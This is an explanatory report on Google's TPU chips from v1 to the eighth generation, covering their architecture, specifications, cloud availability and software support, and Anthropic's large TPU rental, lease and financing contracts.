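# Google's TPU generations and who outside Google can use them

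## What is a TPU, and what changed from v1 to the eighth generation?

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind speech recognition, translation and chatbots. Google has used TPUs in its own data centres since 2015 and rented them out through Google Cloud since 2018. In 2026 it began placing them in other companies' data centres. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which come mainly from Nvidia. GPUs were originally built to draw images and can do many kinds of parallel work. A TPU is much less flexible because nearly everything on it is designed to multiply large grids of numbers, or matrices, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

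Google built the first TPU for its own use. Amin Vahdat (2026), Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, traces the project in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* to internal demand from services such as voice recognition and language translation. Google feared that these services would outgrow its data centres if they became popular. It put version 1 into service in 2015 and disclosed it in May 2016. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), writing from inside Google, recall in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that few people expected a software company to make chips.

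The first TPU did only inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. It could not do training, the much longer process of setting a model's numerical weights from data.

### How the chip multiplies

The core of every TPU is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells through which numbers move in step. A small product shows how it works:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

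The left matrix holds the inputs and the middle one holds the weights. The top-left entry in the result is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the other three are calculated the same way.

A 2×2 array has four cells, each with a multiplier and an adder. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. The weights stay in place while inputs enter from the left. The top row takes in 1 and then 3, and the bottom row takes in 2 and then 4, starting one step later. At each step, a cell multiplies its input by its weight and adds the total arriving from the cell above. It then sends the new total down and the input to the right.

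| Step | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) | Answers out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 2×7 + 5 = 19 | | 19 |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 4×7 + 15 = 43 | 2×8 + 6 = 22 | 43 and 22 |
| 4 | | | | 4×8 + 18 = 50 | 50 |

The array did eight multiplications but read only eight numbers from memory, half as many as a processor that fetched both numbers for each multiplication. The saving grows with the width of the grid. The array in v1 was 256 cells on a side, so each input was used in 256 multiplications as it crossed the grid, and the partial totals never went back to memory. With 65,536 cells each doing two operations per cycle, at 700 million cycles a second, v1 peaked at about 92 trillion operations a second.

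### Why memory and links hold large models back

The grid can't calculate faster than memory supplies it with numbers. Ordinary memory was a bottleneck in v1, according to Jouppi and colleagues, and every TPU since has used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor.

Even HBM can't supply data nearly as fast as the chip can process it. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, a seventh-generation Ironwood chip can do 4,614 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers but read only about 7.4 trillion bytes a second, so it must do about 625 operations per byte to stay busy. A chatbot writes its answer one word-fragment at a time, and the chip must read the weights again for each fragment. With a single user, each one-byte weight is used for only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the grid sits idle more than 99% of the time.

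Operators work around this by processing hundreds of requests together, so that each reading of the weights serves them all. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for every conversation. These compete with the weights for memory space and bandwidth, and they take up more of both as conversations get longer.

Then there is sheer size. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would overflow the four Ironwood chips on a board before it had stored anything else. So large models have to span many chips, which must exchange partial results at nearly every layer. Ironwood's six direct links carry 600 gigabytes a second in each direction, less than a tenth of what the chip can read from its own memory. The general data-centre network gives each chip about 12.5. Hence the importance of the pod, the largest group of TPUs that Google joins by direct links. (A slice is the part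 of a pod that one customer rents.)

### From v1 to Ironwood

Peak speeds mean little without their precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4, while INT8 uses 8 bits for whole numbers. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but makes the numbers less exact. The specifications come from Google. Jouppi and colleagues cover v2 to v4, Google Cloud's documentation covers v5e and its successors, and *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the newest chips.

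| Generation | Year | Purpose | Peak per chip, trillion operations a second | HBM per chip | Largest pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2015 | Inference | 92 (INT8) | None; 8 GB of ordinary memory | None |
| v2 | 2017 | Training and inference | 46 (BF16) | 16 GB | 256 |
| v3 | 2018 | Training and inference | 123 (BF16) | 32 GB | 1,024 |
| v4 | 2021 | Training and inference | 275 (BF16) | 32 GB | 4,096 |
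| v5e | 2023 | Cheaper training and inference | 197 (BF16) | 16 GB | 256 |
| v5p | 2023 | Large-scale training | 459 (BF16) | 95 GB | 8,960 |
| Trillium (v6e) | 2024 | Inference and smaller training runs | 918 (BF16) | 32 GB | 256 |
| Ironwood (TPU7x) | 2025 | Large-scale training and inference | 2,307 (BF16); 4,614 (FP8) | 192 GB | 9,216 |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | Large-scale training | 12,600 (FP4) | 216 GB | 9,600 |
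| TPU 8i | 2026 | Inference | 10,100 (FP4) | 288 GB | 1,152 |

TPU v2 was rated at half as many operations per second as v1, but it could train models. Training is harder than running a finished model because the chip must run the model forward, measure the error, work backwards through every layer to adjust the weights, and repeat the process with new data. 8-bit integers are too coarse for those adjustments, so Google used BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 bits for the exponent, which sets how large or small a number can be, and only 7 for the fraction, which sets how exact it is. The standard 16-bit format has 5 and 10. Google had found that neural networks need range more than exactness, and later low-precision formats from other designers have also favored range.

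The second generation also introduced the pod. Each v2 chip was linked directly to four neighbours in a 2D torus, a flat grid whose opposite edges are connected. This let 256 chips train one model in step. Jouppi and colleagues show that the v2 block diagram still fits every training TPU up to Ironwood, although later chips have more and bigger parts. They work for Google, but the specifications support their claim.

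In v3, Google doubled the number of multiplier grids per chip and quadrupled the number of chips in a pod. The power rating of a full pod rose 5.6-fold, or about 40% per chip. Air could no longer remove the heat, so Google has cooled its training TPUs with liquid ever since.

The larger change came in v4, when Google added a third dimension to the torus that connects the chips, giving each chip six neighbours. With 4,096 chips, a message between the two most distant chips makes 24 hops in a 16×16×16 block, compared with 64 in a flat 64×64 grid. Google built the block from cubes of 64 chips, one cube to a rack, and joined the cubes through optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another.

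Because the mirrors can turn within milliseconds, the wiring of a v4 pod is adjustable. Jouppi and colleagues describe three practical effects. When a machine fails, the switches connect a spare cube in its place. A job that needs 128 chips can use any two free cubes, whereas on v3 it had to wait for 128 idle chips side by side. Google can also use each rack as soon as it arrives, while a v3 pod couldn't be used until all 1,024 chips and their cables had passed their tests.

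With the fifth generation, Google began to sell two grades of TPU. The economical v5e has 16 GB of memory and comes in pods of 256 chips. The v5p has six times the memory and comes in pods of 8,960. Trillium, the sixth generation, came only in the "e" grade. Its peak speed is twice that of the v5p, but it has a third of the memory and its pods have only 256 chips. Jouppi and colleagues at Google class Trillium as an inference chip and leave it out of their history of training machines, but Google Cloud offers it for training, fine-tuning and serving.

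Ironwood returned to the large format, with twice the memory of v5p and pods of 9,216 chips. It is also the first TPU to run FP8 in hardware at twice its BF16 rate. Earlier chips such as v5e and Trillium doubled their BF16 rate only with 8-bit integers, and ran FP8 no faster than BF16.

Ironwood's pods have an odd size because Google planned for breakdowns. Many jobs at Google use 2,048 chips, or 32 cubes. Four such jobs take 128 of a pod's 144 cubes and leave 16 as spares. The pod has 2,304 host computers, one for every four TPUs. If each host worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would be up at once only about a tenth of the time. Without spares and adjustable wiring, a job across the full pod would therefore rarely run uninterrupted.

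Memory capacity and bandwidth have not increased with every TPU generation. Trillium has far less memory than v5p, and the TPU 8t reads its memory about 12% more slowly than Ironwood does. Google has been making different trade-offs for different buyers and jobs since 2023 at the latest. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, nonetheless finds an "unambiguous" trend of each generation prioritizing memory capacity, bandwidth and efficient inference.

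### Two chips in April 2026, four systems by November

In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). Earlier generations had also included two designs: v4 had a lighter version for inference, and v5 came as v5e and v5p. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* therefore overstates the change when it calls this the first time the programme had shipped two distinct designs. The 8t and 8i do differ more than those earlier pairs did, with differences in memory, some internal units and the shape of their network.

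Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google made separate chips for training and inference because hardware takes years to develop and the company had foreseen a surge in inference as customers put AI models and agents into service. Both chips can do either job, but each is more efficient at its own. Training needs arithmetic and wide connections, while inference needs more memory per unit of arithmetic. Google's engineers illustrated this at the Hot Chips conference with a quiz about two unlabelled chips, in which the larger one with more memory was for inference, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

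The 8t keeps the 3D torus and doubles the bandwidth of the links between chips. For training runs too large for one pod, Google built a separate network, Virgo, which can connect more than 134,000 of these chips.

The 8i replaces the torus with a network Google calls Boardfly. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each word fragment to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Those sub-networks may be on any chip in the system, so a torus, which wires each chip only to its neighbours, suits these models badly. In a torus of 1,024 chips (8×8×16), data may need up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops to get from one chip to another. Boardfly puts four chips on a board, connects eight boards into a group and links up to 36 groups through optical switches. Gupta and Mugazambi say its maximum is seven hops, and they claim up to 50% better latency where communication dominates.

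The 8i also has 384 MB of very fast memory on the chip itself, three times as much as Ironwood. Vahdat writes that this keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". For a large model, that can be true of only a small part at a time, because the HBM alongside is 750 times bigger. Gupta and Mugazambi claim only that the chip can hold more of the stored results from earlier in a conversation, so it spends less time waiting for them.

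Google added two more systems on 9 November 2026, neither of which needed a new processor. The TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t and is for confidential inference. Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a model can work only on decrypted data. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes the 8tx as processing this data inside a hardware enclave that isolates both the customer's data and the model's weights. The intended buyers are governments and regulated companies.

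Its host processors come from AMD, while the 8t and 8i use Google's own Axion. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google probably chose AMD because the confidential-computing software it has already had audited runs only on x86 processors, which include AMD's chips but not Axion.

The TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, for models that work through very long documents or histories. Google promises twice the 8i's arithmetic, on-chip memory and HBM bandwidth in the same rack space, but has published no specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* doubles the 8i's figures to estimate about 20,200 trillion operations a second at FP4. Because memory bandwidth and arithmetic both double, their ratio stays the same. The higher density keeps more of a model close together, so data crosses the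 network less often. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon".

### What "nearly three times" compares

Vahdat credits the 8t with nearly three times the computing performance of the previous generation per pod. The sum behind the claim is simple:

- **Ironwood:** 9,216 chips × 4.614 petaFLOPS = 42.5 exaFLOPS, at FP8
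- **TPU 8t:** 9,600 chips × 12.6 petaFLOPS = 121 exaFLOPS, at FP4

FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion FLOPS, and an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS. The ratio is 2.85, but the two figures are for different precisions. An FP8 number can take up to 256 values and an FP4 number only 16, so the newer pod does more operations, but less precise ones.

Google's published specifications for the 8t don't include an FP8 peak, so we can only estimate how it compares with Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi write that native FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix units. If they mean double the FP8 rate, the 8t reaches about 6.3 petaFLOPS at FP8, and a full pod reaches about 60.5 exaFLOPS, 1.4 times as much as an Ironwood pod.

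The 8t's peak speedup over Ironwood depends on the precision a calculation needs. Ironwood has no native FP4, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes, so calculations that tolerate 4-bit numbers get the full 2.85-times speedup. Google's engineers acknowledged at Hot Chips that not every function tolerates them, and ServeTheHome reports that the 8t has to handle training runs that mix precisions. Based on peak rates, such a run should be between 1.4 and 2.85 times as fast as on Ironwood, though those rates don't show how much of the peak it would reach in practice.

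Gupta and Mugazambi give the 8i's peak as 10.1 petaFLOPS at FP4, while heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 exaFLOPS at FP8 for a pod of 1,152 chips, which is also 10.1 petaFLOPS per chip. Both can be right if the chip runs FP4 and FP8 at the same speed, much as Trillium does with FP8 and BF16. In that case, the 8i inference chip would be faster at 8 bits than the 8t training chip, provided the estimate of 6.3 petaFLOPS for the 8t is correct.

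Jouppi and colleagues at Google report a 3,600-fold rise in peak performance per pod from v2 to Ironwood, but this also compares BF16 on v2 with FP8 on Ironwood. With BF16 on both, the rise is about 1,800-fold.

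## Which generations could outsiders rent, and what did Google keep for itself?

Google has rented out at least one chip from every TPU generation from the second through the seventh. It kept the first generation and a later inference chip, v4i, for its own services. Customers were still waiting for the eighth generation in early December 2026. After announcing a chip, Google has taken from a few months to just over a year to make it generally available, meaning that any Google Cloud customer may order it.

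### When each generation reached customers

Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* (2026) give launch dates for v2, v3, Trillium and Ironwood but have no launch entries for v4, v5e or v5p. The remaining dates come from Google's announcements and technical papers.

| Chip | Google's own use | Announced | Beta or preview | General availability | Months from announcement to general availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
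| v1 | 2015 | May 2016 | Never | Never | – |
| v2 | By 2017 | May 2017 | February 2018 | June 2018 | 13 |
| v3 | By 2018 | May 2018 | October 2018 | January 2019 | 9 |
| v4i | 2020 | 2021 | Never | Never | – |
| v4 | 2020 | May 2021 | May 2022 | Date unclear | 12 to preview alone |
| v5e | By 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | Late 2023 | Under 4 |
| v5p | By December 2023 | December 2023 | Date unclear | April 2024 | 4 |
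| Trillium (v6e) | By December 2024 | May 2024 | October 2024 | December 2024 | 7 |
| Ironwood (TPU7x) | Date unclear | April 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 | 12 |
| TPU 8t and 8i | Date unclear | April 2026 | None announced | Not yet | Over 7 so far |
| TPU 8tx and 8i Max | Date unclear | November 2026 | None announced | Not yet | Under 1 so far |

The first generation outsiders could rent was v2. The "Cloud TPU" that Google put on sale in February 2018 had a peak of 180 trillion operations a second, matching four v2 chips at about 46 trillion each. Outsiders used v1 only indirectly, through services such as Google Translate. The same seems to be true of v4i, the air-cooled inference version of v4. The release notes never mention v4i, though this is weak evidence because they also omit the launch of v4. But they do mention v4 in other entries, and Google has never advertised v4i as a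 cloud product.

Customers who wanted many v2 or v3 chips at once waited longer than the table suggests. At first they could rent only single devices of four chips. Whole pods and slices of pods became generally available in December 2019, 17 months after single v2 devices and 10 months after single v3 devices.

Google also started using some generations before outsiders could, which the announcement dates don't show. It began using v4 in 2020, a year before announcing it and more than 16 months before the public preview. By the preview, Google had already trained and published PaLM, its largest language model at the time, using v4. The gap was shorter for Trillium, which Google opened to all customers in December 2024. In the same announcement, Google said it had used the chip to train Gemini 2.0.

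Customers don't necessarily all get chips on the same day when a TPU generation becomes generally available. In the week Trillium reached that stage, Google was delivering the first large batches to some of its biggest cloud customers.

The eighth generation is still at the announcement stage. On 22 April, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) promised in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that the 8t and 8i would reach cloud customers "soon", and Quartz (2026) reported that Google meant later in the year. In June, Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs* page had a form for contacting the sales team. As of early December, none of the four systems listed as "coming soon" in mid-November appears to have launched. The wait for the 8t and 8i is therefore already slightly longer than it was for Trillium, though it would not match Ironwood's until the spring of 2027.

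### How a developer gets TPUs

A developer chooses a generation, a location and a slice size, and Google supplies virtual machines with the chips attached. Until June 2021 customers could reach the chips only from a separate machine over a network. Since then they have been able to log in to the TPU's host computer and install whatever they like. In June 2026 Google also began letting customers order TPUs through Compute Engine, its ordinary service for renting virtual machines.

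Customers trade price against certainty when they choose how to rent:

| Way of renting | How long | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | As long as the customer wants | The chips may be out of stock |
| Spot (originally "preemptible") | Until Google wants the chips back | Cheap, but a job can lose its chips at any time |
| Flex-start | Up to 7 days | The customer can't fix the start time |
| Calendar reservation | 1 to 90 days | The customer must book ahead and stick to the dates |
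| Long-term reservation | Usually a year or more | The customer pays even when the chips are idle |

Spot capacity suits jobs that save their progress often, because they can resume from the last save if they lose their chips. Google introduced flex-start and calendar reservations as previews in 2025, for customers who need many chips briefly and don't want a long contract. Customers using calendar reservations can check availability up to 120 days ahead.

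Each customer also has a quota, which caps how many chips of a given type it can use in a given location. A higher quota lets a customer request more chips, but Google may have none free. In November 2024, Google Cloud added queues for TPU requests to its web console to help with "stockout issues". A queued request waits until chips become free or the customer cancels it.

Google doesn't install every generation everywhere, so what customers can rent depends on location. In June 2018, paying customers could rent TPUs in two zones in the United States, one in Europe and one in Asia. A third American zone was reserved for a free research programme, now called the TPU Research Cloud.

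Researchers apply to this programme, and those Google accepts get free TPU time for a limited period. Google expects them to publish their results or share their code, and they still pay for other cloud services such as storage. The programme has let university groups and independent researchers train models they couldn't otherwise have afforded. But Google chooses which TPUs to lend, and users have mostly worked with older generations. Anyone who only wants to experiment can use Colab, Google's online programming notebook, which by 2020 offered a small TPU device for free.

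Google has sold access to full pods since 2019, when the largest had 1,024 chips. A medium-sized company could plausibly rent a 256-chip Trillium pod, but it is unclear from Google's public terms who can rent one of Ironwood's 9,216-chip pods. Renting one almost certainly requires a negotiated contract, since Google would have to set aside 144 racks for one customer while it is short of chips. That limits whole Ironwood pods to leading AI labs and a few very large companies.

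But few customers need every chip in a pod to be directly linked. A method called Multislice lets a training job use several slices, in the same pod or in different ones. The slices exchange data over the slower data-centre network. This works well when each slice holds a full copy of the model and trains on different data, because the slices then only need to combine their results once per training step.

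### The software condition

Customers who rent TPUs can't simply run programs written for Nvidia's GPUs on them. Developers describe a neural network in a framework, a library of ready-made operations, and Google's compiler, XLA, turns this description into instructions for the chip. XLA merges neighbouring operations so that intermediate results needn't go back to memory, and it divides large matrices into blocks that fit the multiplier grid.

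XLA does this best when the size of every matrix is known in advance. If a new input has a different size, XLA may have to compile the program again, which can take minutes for a large model. Developers often avoid this by padding inputs to a few standard lengths. Padding a text of 700 word fragments to 1,024, for example, wastes almost a third of the positions the chip processes.

Google designed this system around its own frameworks. When Cloud TPUs went on sale in 2018, they ran Google's TensorFlow. JAX, a newer Google framework that also relies on XLA, later became the main choice for large models on TPUs. But most AI researchers outside Google came to use PyTorch, which began at Facebook. PyTorch support for TPUs became generally available only in August 2020, 26 months after the chips did.

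Even then, PyTorch was awkward to use on TPUs. PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which is called eager mode and lets a developer stop anywhere to inspect the numbers. The TPU version, PyTorch/XLA, instead recorded the operations and compiled them together when the program needed a result. A line that printed a number halfway through could force it to compile and run early, so code that was fast on a GPU could be slow on a TPU until someone found the cause. In March 2023, Google Cloud still described support for changing matrix sizes as under development.

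Some customers switched frameworks instead. Lightricks, which makes video-editing software, moved the code for its 13-billion-parameter video models to JAX on TPUs. Google Cloud reports in a marketing case study that this increased Lightricks' daily training steps by 40%, a figure that combines the effects of new software and new hardware. The example shows that a company could gain from the move, but that getting the most out of TPUs could mean rewriting a working system.

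In April 2026 Google announced TorchTPU, which supports eager mode and is meant to run existing PyTorch models without changes. At that point only selected customers could try it. By mid-November Google was presenting it as an open-source product for training and inference, with public documentation.

TorchTPU also changed how customers serve finished models. Many use vLLM or SGLang, open-source programs that group users' requests and manage the memory each conversation uses. Both now have separate TPU versions for JAX and PyTorch models, so a company that serves a PyTorch model with vLLM on GPUs can keep using PyTorch and vLLM when it tries TPUs.

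XLA still compiles PyTorch code for TPUs, so changes in input size can cause delays. Many companies have also written their own low-level routines in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to speed up critical steps. TorchTPU can't run these routines, so someone has to replace or rewrite them.

Google's best-tested tools for very large jobs are still built on JAX. They include MaxText, its model code for large-scale training, and Tunix, its library for refining trained models. Vahdat and Lohmeyer name JAX and Pathways, Google's system for coordinating many chips, as the software for joining more than a million TPUs into one training cluster. A small team can now reasonably start with PyTorch, but a lab planning to use tens of thousands of chips still has good reason to choose JAX.

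### Apple's training runs beside Google's

Apple gave one of the clearest early accounts of outside use in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), its paper on the models behind its AI features. It trained the larger model, which runs on Apple's servers, on 8,192 v4 chips, and the smaller one, which runs on phones and other devices, on 2,048 v5p chips. Apple's training software was built on JAX.

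Apple rented the 8,192 v4 chips, enough to fill two pods, as eight slices of 1,024 and joined them over the data-centre network. The v5p chips formed a single slice, less than a quarter of a pod. Apple reported that training the server model achieved about 52% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate, so splitting the job into slices evidently didn't slow training severely.

Google had trained PaLM two years earlier on 6,144 chips of the same generation, v4, split evenly between two pods, and achieved about 46% of peak performance. Apple used a third more chips for its server model. The two utilisation figures aren't directly comparable, because PaLM was a different and probably much larger model and Apple had the benefit of two more years of software improvements.

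Google trained the largest version of Gemini 1.0, released in December 2023, on v4 pods in several data centres. It didn't disclose the total number of chips, so outsiders can't compare the size of that run with Apple's. Google used both v4 and v5e for the Gemini 1.0 family, then Trillium for Gemini 2.0.

These runs suggest that a rich customer could rent as many chips as Google had used for a leading model about two years earlier, though they don't show that outsiders could match what Google was using at the time. Apple is one of the world's largest companies, so we can't infer much from its experience about what a start-up or university could get.

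### How Google divides its computing power

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has disclosed one figure that comes close to a split between outside and internal use. In April 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that just over half of the company's machine-learning compute that year would go to the cloud business, according to MarketBeat. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi has given a similar figure, about half or slightly more, in remarks published by Alphabet.

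Alphabet's figure covers all machine-learning compute, including Nvidia GPUs, so it doesn't show that outsiders rent half of Google's TPUs. Suppose, for illustration, that TPUs provide 80% of the compute, GPUs provide the other 20%, and the cloud business gets 50% of the total. If the cloud business got all the GPUs, it would use 37.5% of TPU capacity (30 of the 80 points). If it got none, it would use 62.5% (50 of the 80).

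The cloud business also uses chips to run Gemini for paying companies, which buy the model's answers but can't run their own models on the chips. Outsiders must therefore control a smaller share of TPUs than the cloud business does, and Alphabet hasn't said how much smaller. The figure was also a plan for the year, so it doesn't show how much customers had used by December.

Alphabet has been clearer about who gets capacity first. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked Pichai how the company divides scarce capacity. He said it starts with what Google DeepMind, its AI lab, needs to develop leading models, then plans for Search, YouTube, the cloud business and other areas. He added that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand.

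He gave the same order of priority in July. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google was keeping "the bulk" of its TPUs, in contrast to the hardware it had begun to deliver to customers' own data centres. The bulk includes the chips that Google rents out through its cloud, so we can't infer from this how much Google uses itself.

Customer counts don't settle the question either. In October, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, cited more than "100 significant TPU customers" (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). Less than two weeks later, Vahdat put the number at nearly 100, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Neither explained what counts as a customer. Both were probably counting only larger customers, since anyone with a cloud account can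 apply to rent a few chips. Even among those, a single AI lab may use more TPUs than dozens of the others combined.

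## How did rival AI labs get TPUs, and when did Google start selling them?

AI labs that compete with Google first rented TPUs through Google Cloud, like other customers. Since 2025, the biggest have also been able to lease or buy whole racks for data centres that Google doesn't run. Google recorded its first revenue from selling data-centre TPU systems in 2026. Hobbyists and manufacturers had been able to buy the Edge TPU, a much smaller chip that runs small models inside cameras and other devices, since 2019.

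Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it filed to go public in October 2026 and had to disclose its main contracts.

### Anthropic's deals up to April 2026

Anthropic chose Google Cloud as a supplier in early 2023, around the time Google first invested in Anthropic. That November the two companies announced that Anthropic would run Claude on Google's new v5e chips.

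In October 2025, Anthropic announced a far larger deal to use up to one million TPUs. It valued the expansion at tens of billions of dollars and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. A million Ironwood chips would fill about 108 full pods. But one million is a maximum, so the announcement doesn't show how many chips Anthropic received.

Broadcom, which helps Google turn its TPU designs into working hardware, took orders directly, as well as Google Cloud. In December 2025 its chief executive, Hock Tan, named Anthropic as the customer behind two orders worth $21 billion in total, the first for complete Ironwood racks. Anthropic had therefore ordered data-centre TPUs before Google had any hardware revenue of its own to report.

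On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Google and Broadcom would supply it with several gigawatts of computing power from future TPUs, starting in 2027. Broadcom put the figure at about 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. This adds to the gigawatt from the October deal, which was already coming online. Broadcom also committed to design and supply future TPUs for Google through 2031, so it will probably remain part of any large TPU deal for years.

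### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The contract terms became public on 26 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a US company files before its first public share sale. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic originally reported a minimum commitment to Google of about $114.5 billion through July 2033. Anthropic must pay any shortfall, however little capacity it uses, and can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The amendment raised the minimum to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). That is about $16.5 billion a year if Anthropic spreads its spending evenly.

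Separately, Anthropic has signed equipment leases with Broadcom worth $161.2 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Reuters, which saw the prospectus before it became public, described a single five-year TPU lease of $125.2 billion in a story that KSL ran as *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The $36 billion difference is roughly the size of an earlier chip-leasing deal for Anthropic, so the larger figure may include both leases.

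Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity arrives.

### Does the "$400 billion" total hold up?

Press reports have put Anthropic's TPU spending at about $400 billion. That total almost certainly comes from adding the figures in the original prospectus ($114.5 billion, $161.2 billion and $125 billion), which sum to $400.7 billion. With the amended Google minimum and the full range of the estimate, the total is between $407.5 billion and $432.5 billion.

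| Part of the total | Amount | How firm it is | Is it all for TPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud minimum | $121.3 billion | Signed, and payable regardless of use | Reportedly not disclosed |
| Broadcom leases | $161.2 billion | Signed | Almost certainly, including networking equipment |
| Capacity for 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | Committed, but the amount is an estimate | Yes |

Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs and sells storage and other services, so some of the $121.3 billion may not be for TPUs. The estimate for 2028–2031 is even less certain, and Anthropic left it out of its table of contractual obligations.

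The signed contracts total $282.5 billion. If none of the Google minimum is for TPUs, the signed TPU total falls to $161.2 billion, but it is probably much nearer the higher figure because TPUs are the main thing Anthropic gets from Google. An estimate of $400 billion is too high for signed TPU contracts but reasonable as a rough forecast of what Anthropic will spend with Google and on TPUs.

Even these sums assume that the contracts don't overlap. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, warns that several of the prospectus's broader measures do overlap, so readers can't simply add them up. The overlap helps explain why totals for all of Anthropic's computing vary so widely. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion from the original filing.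 By 10 November, Anthropic's reported purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of that is for computing, and much of it goes to suppliers other than Google.

### How the chip lease works

When Anthropic rents from Google Cloud, Google owns the chips and runs the building. The Broadcom leases divide those jobs among several companies:

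1. Google designs the TPU with Broadcom's help. Broadcom arranges manufacturing and supplies the finished chips with networking equipment.
2. Investors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the equipment. It borrows money and buys the chips from Broadcom.
3. Anthropic leases the chips for five years and pays rent every quarter.
4. Other companies provide the site and the power, and run the data centre on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic names Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, as one of them.
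5. When the lease ends, the vehicle still owns the chips and can lease them again or sell them.

Five-year-old AI chips may not be worth much, which is a problem for anyone who has lent money against them. Broadcom therefore offers what it calls residual value support, which generally means a promise to cover some of the loss if the equipment is worth less than the lenders expected.

The newest of these vehicles is worth $63 billion, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior loans, which the vehicle must repay first, and Broadcom's support covers an amount equal to those loans. Blackstone, an investment firm, is providing the committed part of the junior debt. The announcement refers to Broadcom "XPUs", a general name for custom AI chips, but these are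 almost certainly TPUs because the deal is tied to the computing agreement with deliveries from 2027.

An earlier vehicle used much the same structure. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which drew on press reports in June, described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Blackstone and Apollo were selling to lenders. The TPUs were reportedly going to sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* pieced together other companies' filings and found about $35 billion of debt in the vehicle, of which Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips lost their value, Broadcom would bear most of the loss.

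Broadcom has also agreed to accept IOUs from Anthropic in place of some of the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract, which took effect on 31 March 2026. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees under the equipment lease, and Anthropic can cover those fees by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes. The notes give Anthropic more time to pay but no cash, so press descriptions of a $42 billion "loan" are a little misleading.

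If Anthropic paid the $125.2 billion in 20 equal quarterly instalments, each would be about $6.3 billion. The notes could then cover between six and seven instalments, or about a third of the rent.

The delay is expensive. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic doesn't pay in cash either. Each quarter the interest joins the debt and starts earning interest itself. After five years, $1 billion of postponed rent would become

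$$\$1\text{ billion}\times\left(1+\frac{0.09}{4}\right)^{20}\approx \$1.56\text{ billion}.$$

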